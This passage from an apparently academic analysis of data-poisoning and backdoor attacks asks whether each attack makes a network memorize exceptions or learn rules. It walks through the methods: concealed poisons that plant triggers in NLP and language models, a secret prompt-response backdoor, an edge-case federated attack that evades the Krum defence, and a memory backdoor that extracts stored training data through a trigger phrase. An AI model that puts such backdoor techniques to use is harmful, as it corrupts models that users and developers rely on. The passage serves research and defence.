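Scored this way, a backdoor's success rate has the same limitation as an instance-poisoning rate. It measures how likely one bag is to get through, averaged over many trained networks, but not how broad the exception is within any one network. Suppose the sticker works in 10 of 100 trials. Every network might pass 10% of stickered bags, in which case none has learned a sticker rule. Or ten networks might have learned the rule and pass every stickered bag, while the other ninety pass none.

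Testing two stickered bags on each network would be enough to distinguish these cases. Both bags would get through in about 1% of trials in the first case, if the two results were independent, and in 10% in the second. Souri and colleagues used 1,000 triggered pictures per network in their comparison of backdoor attacks, which is enough to measure scope directly. They reported results ranging from low success to success on almost every triggered picture, which suggests that averages hide large differences between networks.

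### Phrases that never appear in the training data

Hidden triggers also work in text, where it is easier than in pictures to check that the poisons don't contain the trigger. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) made a sentiment classifier treat negative sentences as positive whenever they mentioned "James Bond: No Time to Die". None of the poisons contained any word or word fragment from the film's title.

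They began with negative sentences that contained the film's title and labeled them "positive". Their program then replaced the words one at a time. To choose each replacement, it simulated one training step on the altered sentence and estimated which new word would most reduce the adversarial loss on a set of 50 sentences about the film. It continued until no words from the title remained. MetaPoison is similar, but it simulates two training steps and its loss covers a single target instead of many inputs that share a phrase.

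Wallace and colleagues added 50 poisons to 67,439 training examples and tested the classifier on 100 negative sentences about the film. The classifier labeled 49% of them positive, and 100% when the poisons contained the film's title. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points in either case.

The poisons don't include the title, so the classifier must have learned to respond to something that the title and the poisons have in common inside the model. This could be a similarity between names. Wallace and colleagues, for example, trained a language model on complaints about products such as a "Microsoft iPad" to make it write negative text about the "Apple iPhone". A model that represents the two names similarly would apply the complaints to both, as an exemplar-based learner would.

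Wallace and colleagues concluded that feature collision can't be the only reason the attack works. When they plotted the features of the film sentences and the poisons in a clean classifier, many poisons lay farther from the film sentences than ordinary training sentences did. In a classifier trained on the poisons, some poisons did lie close to the film sentences.

The attack's success on the chosen phrase also doesn't show whether it affects other phrases. If the classifier responds to a property that the film's title shares with the poisons, other titles with that property might make it label negative reviews as positive too. The small loss of accuracy doesn't rule this out, because few test sentences would contain such titles.

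The hidden attack was weaker on harder tasks. With 150 poisons, the language model wrote negative text in nearly 20% of its continuations of "Apple iPhone". A translation system turned the German for "iced coffee" into "hot coffee" in just over 40% of test sentences, but only after Wallace and colleagues allowed the word "coffee" in the poisons and repeated some of them.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea for a much more specific effect. They optimized the poisons so that a language model trained from scratch would give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. The owners of a text collection could then prove that someone had trained a model on it. Owners can also plant unusual sentences and check whether the model repeats them, but this relies on the model memorizing its training data, which developers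 try to prevent. The poisons made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. The probability that the model's responses would match the secret so well by chance was below 10<sup>−55</sup>.

A link between one secret prompt and one response looks like a stored fact, and it is about as specific as an exception can be. But the model can't have memorized it in Feldman's sense, because there is no training example to leave out. Whether the model has learned anything broader depends on how it responds to similar prompts, so a match on the secret prompt alone can't settle the question.

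## Attacks that affect some inputs but not all

Some attacks are broader than an attack on one bag but narrower than a sticker that works on any bag. They may cause errors on a fixed list of pictures, on a cluster of similar objects, or on rare inputs. The usual names don't sort these attacks well. *Fragile Giants* (2024), a study of attacks on groups of similar inputs, defines targeted attacks as attacks on a specific set of points and gives backdoors as a prominent example, although a backdoor also affects pictures that nobody has taken yet.

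### A hundred pictures with arbitrary labels

A company that sells a trained network may later want to prove that a copy is its own. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) proposed watermarking the network by training it to give wrong answers that only the company knows. They gave each of 100 abstract images a random class, such as "automobile", and trained the network on these images together with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They call the images a trigger set and the result a backdoor.

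The watermarked networks gave all 100 images their assigned labels. Networks trained without the trigger set matched 7% of the labels on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, which is close to chance. Accuracy on ordinary test images changed by less than half a percentage point.

Because nothing connects the 100 labels, the network has to store each one. Leaving out one image should affect the network's prediction for that image about as much as leaving out the whole set, since the other images hold no information about its label. The average memorization score on CIFAR-10 would be about 1.00 − 0.07 = 0.93, almost the same as for the smuggler's mislabelled scan. Every additional exception needs another training image, and the network has no basis for giving a new abstract image any particular label. The images are all abstract, but that shared feature doesn't predict their labels.

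The watermark depends on the network memorizing each image's label instead of learning a rule. To prove ownership in public, the company has to reveal some of the images, and if the network had learned a rule, a rival could work it out from those few examples. Adi and colleagues therefore chose images and labels at random, so that nobody could infer the rest from the revealed ones.

The stored list was hard to remove. Networks trained on the trigger set from the start kept roughly the same accuracy on it through four kinds of further training, including some that updated every layer. After 20 passes through STL-10, a different set of photographs, a network first trained on CIFAR-10 still gave 72% of the trigger images their assigned labels. When a second trigger set was added to a finished network, the network lost most of those labels as training continued. How long an exception lasts therefore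 seems to depend on when the network learned it, so persistence is poor evidence that the network learned a rule.

Repetition probably helped. Adi and colleagues added two trigger images to every batch of 100, so each one appeared about ten times in every pass through the data, compared with once for an ordinary image.

Their formal definition of a backdoor is any set of inputs together with a function that gives each input a wrong label. A list of 100 pictures meets this definition, and so does the set of all dangerous bags with stickers.

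### Copies of one face

The single-input attack by Chen and colleagues starts from one photograph of a face, which they call the key. The exception is meant to hold on the set

Σ(k) = {clip(k + δ) : δ ∈ [−5, 5]<sup>H×W×3</sup>}

Here k is the key, H and W are its height and width in pixels, and δ adds a random number between −5 and 5 to each of the three colour values of every pixel. The clip function keeps the results between 0 and 255.

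Chen and colleagues drew five images from this set, labelled them with another person's name, and added them to about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. They tested the key and 20 new noisy copies of it. In ten repetitions, the network gave all 21 images that name, with a confidence of almost 1. It never gave that name to noisy copies of other photographs.

The exception holds on images that weren't in the training data, but those images are very similar to ones that were. Random noise in this range typically changes a pixel value by about 2.9 steps on a scale of 255, so the same pixel in two copies differs by about 4 steps. The five poisons are near-duplicates, so removing one should make little difference, as with the duplicated scan.

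A more informative test would use a different photo of the same man. Chen and colleagues describe the goal as getting his "face photos" misclassified, but their test images were copies of a single photo. Accuracy on ordinary images can't show whether the networks misclassify his other photos either, because the test set had only ten images per person. Misclassifying all ten images of one man would lower accuracy by less than 0.08 percentage points. That is smaller than the spread among the poisoned networks, which scored between 97.50% and 97.85%. The clean network scored 97.83%.

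Planting a trigger that anyone can wear, a pair of glasses, took about 50 poisons. At five poisons per face, an attacker could use the same number to plant separate exceptions for ten accomplices. For more than ten, the glasses would take fewer poisons. Chen and colleagues also tested triggers blended into the whole picture, such as a cartoon cat. When they gave the poisoned networks the trigger image alone, with no face, the networks always predicted the adversarial label. These triggers therefore worked without a face, whereas the single-photo attack relies entirely on the face.

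### A group of similar inputs

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, aimed at errors on a whole group of natural inputs, with no trigger. The attacker chooses a filter function F, which is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everything else. Let f<sub>p</sub> be the poisoned network and f<sub>c</sub> the clean one. The damage to the group is

E[1{f<sub>p</sub>(x) ≠ y} − 1{f<sub>c</sub>(x) ≠ y} | F(x) = 1]

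This is the rise in the error rate among members. If the clean network misclassifies 10% of the group and the poisoned network 60%, the damage is 0.5. The same formula with F(x) = 0 gives the collateral damage, which the attacker wants to keep near zero.

The attacker never sees the victim's training data but has similar data of his own. He can define the group by known attributes, such as a combination of education level, race and gender in census records. Or he can train a network, use its features to sort his images into clusters, and pick one. He then takes members of the group from his own data, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the victim's training set.

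Jagielski and colleagues raised the error on one group to 74% with 126 poisons, about 0.5% of the 25,000 CIFAR-10 training images in the experiment. They measured this on test images that neither the attacker nor the network had used. Accuracy outside the group stayed similar.

This passes the unseen-input test, but a learner without any rules would pass it too. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives a new input the most common label among the closest ones. If a cluster contains 40 correctly labelled examples and 60 poisons, mixed together, and the classifier looks at five neighbours, the poisons will be in the majority for about 68% of new members, however many new members there are. Jagielski and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that classifiers that decide locally like this are inherently vulnerable to the attack.

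Unlike stickered bags, members of a natural group already appear in the clean data with correct labels, which counteract the poisons. Jagielski and colleagues therefore set the number of poisons in proportion to the group's size. On photographs of faces, the average damage to the five most affected groups was 0.094 with half as many poisons as group members, 0.140 with equal numbers, and 0.192 with twice as many poisons. The damage to a typical group was presumably smaller.

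*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that some groups in census data are much easier to attack than others, even with the best available attacks. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that groups near the decision boundary may be easier targets, much as Xu and colleagues found for single images.

The damage also depends on how the attacker defines the group. Jagielski and colleagues found that the average damage in the five worst-hit clusters was 0.187 when they clustered CIFAR-10 images by raw pixels and 0.327 when they clustered them by features from the fourth layer of a network. An attack seems to spread best through inputs that the network represents as similar, as exemplar-based generalization predicts.

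The same effect makes several related targets easier to attack together. Jagielski and colleagues found gradient matching 86% more effective when the targets came from a single subpopulation.

The new-combination test suits groups defined by attributes. If the poisons are census records of women with a certain education and race, the researcher can test the network on men with the same education and race, or on women who differ only in education. A network that learned a sharp rule would make errors only on records that match on all three attributes, while an exemplar-based network would also make errors on records that match on two. Collateral damage is an average over everyone outside the group, so errors on a few similar records would barely change it.

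### Rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails* concerns federated learning, in which many phones or organizations train one shared network without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current parameters w to some participants. Each participant i trains on its own n<sub>i</sub> examples and returns new parameters w<sub>i</sub>, and the server averages the changes:

w<sub>next</sub> = w + Σ<sub>i</sub> (n<sub>i</sub> / n<sub>S</sub>)(w<sub>i</sub> − w)

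Here n<sub>S</sub> is the total number of examples in that round. An attacker with a tenth of the examples would see his change shrink to a tenth of its size, but he can multiply it by ten first if he can return any parameters he likes. In a weaker version of the attack, he can only choose his own training data.

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker natural inputs that other participants are unlikely to have. They call these edge cases, meaning inputs with a small but nonzero probability under the ordinary data. For CIFAR-10, they collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the dataset doesn't contain, and labelled them "truck". For handwritten digits, they took sevens from old Swedish church records and labelled them "1". They report that the attacks work when 0.5% to 1% of participants are malicious.

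The attacker had to mix the planes with ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Too few planes gave a weak attack, and so did planes alone.

In another test, Wang and colleagues gave honest participants some of the planes, correctly labelled. The attack weakened as the honest participants' share rose, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of the planes. Correctly labelled neighbours also protected single targets from Bullseye Polytope. Rarity apparently helps the attack on planes in the same way that the sticker helps a trigger backdoor, by ensuring that few clean examples contradict the poisons.

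Wang and colleagues also prove that such backdoors exist under certain conditions, and their proof bears on what the network needs to learn. Suppose that for each edge case, some small change to its pixels would make the clean network predict the attacker's label. The proof picks one layer and looks for a change Δ to its weights with two properties:

- Δx = 0 for the activations x of every ordinary training example, so that these keep their predictions.
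- For every edge case, Δx has the same effect on the layer's output as the small change to the pixels.

A solution exists if the activations of all the examples are linearly independent, meaning that no example's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. This requires at least as many activations in the layer as there are examples. The smallest solution satisfies

‖Δ‖ ≤ ε√m / ρ

where m is the number of edge cases, ε limits the small changes and ρ measures how far the activations are from being linearly dependent. For fixed ε and ρ, four times as many edge cases at most double this bound.

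The proof treats every edge case as a separate constraint, so the backdoor it constructs is a list, and the proof does not cover planes outside that list. The definition of a successful attack likewise requires the network to give each picture in a fixed set its chosen label. A network could meet this definition by memorizing every picture or by learning what Southwest planes look like. Testing it on new photographs of Southwest planes would show whether the exception extends beyond the list, and adding other planes in the same colours would show whether it depends on the livery.

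Rare inputs are also hard to defend without harming honest participants. Krum, a defence that accepts only the update closest to the others, blocked the attack when the attacker could only choose his training data. But it never accepted an update from any participant with Southwest planes, including those who had labelled them correctly. Like the training algorithms in Feldman's argument, it couldn't separate rare but genuine examples from mislabelled ones. An attacker who could choose the parameters he returned got past Krum by keeping them close to the shared network's. Krum could strengthen this version of the attack by accepting his update and ignoring the honest ones.

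### Triggers that occur naturally

A trigger can also be a property that some ordinary inputs already have. In *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020), Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier mislabel green cars. The attacker doesn't have to alter the images at test time, because the cars' color is the trigger.

The network may have learned that green cars belong to the wrong class, which is a rule with two conditions, as with a sticker that works only on suitcases. Or it may have stored the particular cars in the poisoned data. Jagielski and colleagues say that the attack used manually selected green cars and was not tested on a separate set of them, and they class it as an attack that doesn't generalize. If they are right about the test, the experiment fits either account. Testing the network on unseen green cars would show whether it had learned something broader than a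 stored list, and testing it on green trucks would show whether it needs the car as well as the colour.

Words make cleaner natural triggers than colours, because a text either contains a name or doesn't. Wang and colleagues collected tweets that praised the film director Yorgos Lanthimos and labelled them "negative". They count this as an edge case because the dataset otherwise has no such tweets, but the name is also a natural trigger.

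The network could learn from these poisons that any tweet with the name is negative, or that the name reverses a tweet's sentiment. Both rules fit every poison, but they differ on tweets that criticize the director, which the first rule would label negative and the second positive. Testing the network on new tweets that praise the director couldn't show which rule it had learned.

### A different pattern for every image

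In most backdoors, triggered images share a visible pattern. Nguyen and Tran, in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), used a second network, a generator, to draw a different pattern for each image. They also trained the classifier to ignore patterns generated for other images. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2021), Li and colleagues hid a short message in each image as faint noise that depends on both the message and the image.

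The attacker can run the generator on any new image, so the exception isn't limited to a list and needs no further poisons. But unlike a sticker, which can be moved from a suitcase to a guitar case, a pattern in Nguyen and Tran's attack is supposed to stop working when moved to another image. The triggered images share a match between the picture and its pattern, and neither is enough alone. The hidden message in Li and colleagues' attack is closer to an ordinary sticker if the classifier learns to detect some trace that the message leaves in every image.

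To run the new-combination test on these attacks, a researcher has to apply the generator to a new type of object instead of copying the pattern onto it. The researcher would poison only suitcases, run the generator on a dangerous guitar case, and check whether the scanner lets it through.

### An index to stored pictures

*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) combines a learned rule with memorization to steal training data. The researchers trained image classifiers to return pieces of their training images in response to coded patterns. For the image models, they went further than altering the data by tampering with the training program to add a second loss.

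A CIFAR-100 classifier normally returns 100 numbers, one score per class. When it receives a coded pattern, the attacker reads those 100 numbers as the brightness values of a 10 × 10 patch of a stored image. The pattern gives the patch's address:

- One small square shows the image's class by its position.
- A group of squares gives the image's number within the class.
- A bright block marks the part of the picture to return.
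- A line along the bottom edge selects red, green or blue.

A picture consists of nine patches in three colours, so the attacker needs 27 queries to retrieve it. Luzon and colleagues stored 5,000 CIFAR-100 images this way, as 135,000 separate entries. The retrieved images had an average similarity of 0.915 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. Storing them reduced the network's ordinary accuracy from 71.4% to 62.2%.

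Each part of an address has a regular meaning, so the attacker can write down the pattern for any entry without having seen it. But the contents don't follow from the addresses. When Luzon and colleagues used addresses beyond the range in training, the network returned noise because there were no pictures at those addresses.

Similarity also falls as a network stores more images. The same type of network reached 0.977 with 2,000 images, but only about 0.74 with 12,000 and roughly 0.7 with 15,000. A backdoor that only has to recognize a sticker, however, doesn't get worse as the attacker puts the sticker on more bags.

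When the network had to store more handwritten digits than it had capacity for, it learned something like a rule. As the number of stored digits grew, the retrieved pictures looked less like the originals, but a separate classifier recognized them more easily. Luzon and colleagues explain that the network had started drawing the average digit of each class. The class square in the address now made the network draw a typical 7, for example, and the image's number had lost much of its effect.

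A version for a language model uses the phrase "Tell me something you remember about" followed by an eight-character code for each stored text. The codes are hashes, so consecutive entries have unrelated codes. After the model was trained with 10,000 stored programming examples, 96% of its answers passed a check for whether they did the same thing as the original programs. The fixed phrase works like a trigger, and each code retrieves a separate stored text.

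### The seven attacks compared

The scope entries describe what each attack is designed to affect. The designs of the edge-case and green-car attacks, in particular, leave open more than one explanation of what the network learned.

| Attack | Scope | Affected inputs in the training data? | Shared feature | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger set | 100 listed images | Yes, all of them | None that predicts the label | Stored list |
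| One key image | Noisy copies of one photograph | Near-duplicates | Almost the entire picture | Memorized exception that extends to copies |
| Subpopulation poisoning | New members of a natural group | Similar inputs, with right and wrong labels | A few attributes, or overall similarity | Similarity to stored examples is enough |
| Edge-case backdoor | Rare natural inputs | Relabelled examples | Often a visible theme, such as an airline | Stored list or narrow group |
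| Natural trigger | Ordinary inputs with a chosen property | Some of them | A colour, object or name | Rule if it holds on new inputs and combinations |
| Image-specific trigger | Any image with its own generated pattern | Not necessarily | A match between image and pattern, or a hidden message | Rule, but the visible pattern may not transfer |
| Memory backdoor | Addresses used in training | Yes, all of them | The address system | Stored contents with a regular index |

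### How many inputs, and what picks them out

The contrast between a memorized exception and a learned rule combines the question of how many inputs the exception affects with the question of whether a compact feature picks them out. A mislabelled bag is a single input that no compact feature picks out, while a perfect sticker backdoor affects many inputs, all picked out by the sticker. Someone who looks only at these two attacks could easily take the number of affected inputs as evidence of whether such a feature exists.

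Jagielski and colleagues arrange attacks by how many inputs they target. If their filter function selects a single point, the attack is instance poisoning, and if it selects every input, it is an attack on the whole system. *Fragile Giants* and *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* also place subpopulation poisoning between two extremes of scope. But the filter can be any function, from a check for one word to a list of a million unrelated images, so you can't tell from an attack's scope whether a simple feature defines the group it targets.

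In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker chooses a group and adds mislabelled members of it to the training data. If the group is a cluster of images, the errors extend to any number of new images, although no single feature has to determine which ones. The attacker can also choose a group that three attributes define exactly, such as women with a certain education and race. A useful experiment would compare two groups of equal size, one of each kind, and test whether the errors extend beyond each group.

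The Lanthimos tweets come closer to the opposite combination, a simple rule that affects few inputs. Few ordinary tweets mention him, so even a perfectly learned rule about his name would rarely apply. A network with enough capacity could also memorize thousands of unrelated pictures, so the number of affected inputs isn't enough to tell whether a network learned a rule or memorized individual examples.

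The scope of an attack is better measured by how much the affected inputs differ from one another than by how many there are. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and if each can change by any whole number of steps from −5 to 5, there are about 10<sup>3,199</sup> noisy copies of the image, provided no value is near the limits of the scale. If all of these count, the one-face attack affects an enormous number of inputs, even though they all look like the same photograph. Counting only inputs that occur naturally has the opposite problem, because a trigger that never appears in ordinary data would affect none of them.

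"Compact" is also ambiguous. A cluster may have no short description in words but occupy a small region of the network's feature space. If any small region counted as a feature, the noisy copies of one face would share a feature too, and the second question would no longer distinguish between cases. A useful requirement is that the feature keep its effect when the rest of the input changes, which the new-combination test measures. A name in a tweet can meet this requirement, which rules out closeness to one photograph.

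Even with these changes, two of the attacks don't fit. Image-specific triggers have a broad scope because they affect widely different images. But in Nguyen and Tran's version, the pattern stops working when the rest of the image changes, so it fails the compact-feature requirement. The attacker can still use a single procedure, the generator, on every image. The network has to learn a relation between two parts of the input, which a definition based on a feature in one part doesn't cover.

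A network with the memory backdoor can recognize a request by following a rule, but it has to retrieve the answer from memory. A compact feature, the coded pattern, makes the network return part of an image instead of class scores, and which part it returns depends on 135,000 stored entries. This distinction is hard to see in a trigger backdoor with one adversarial label, because the network has nothing left to look up once it has detected the trigger.
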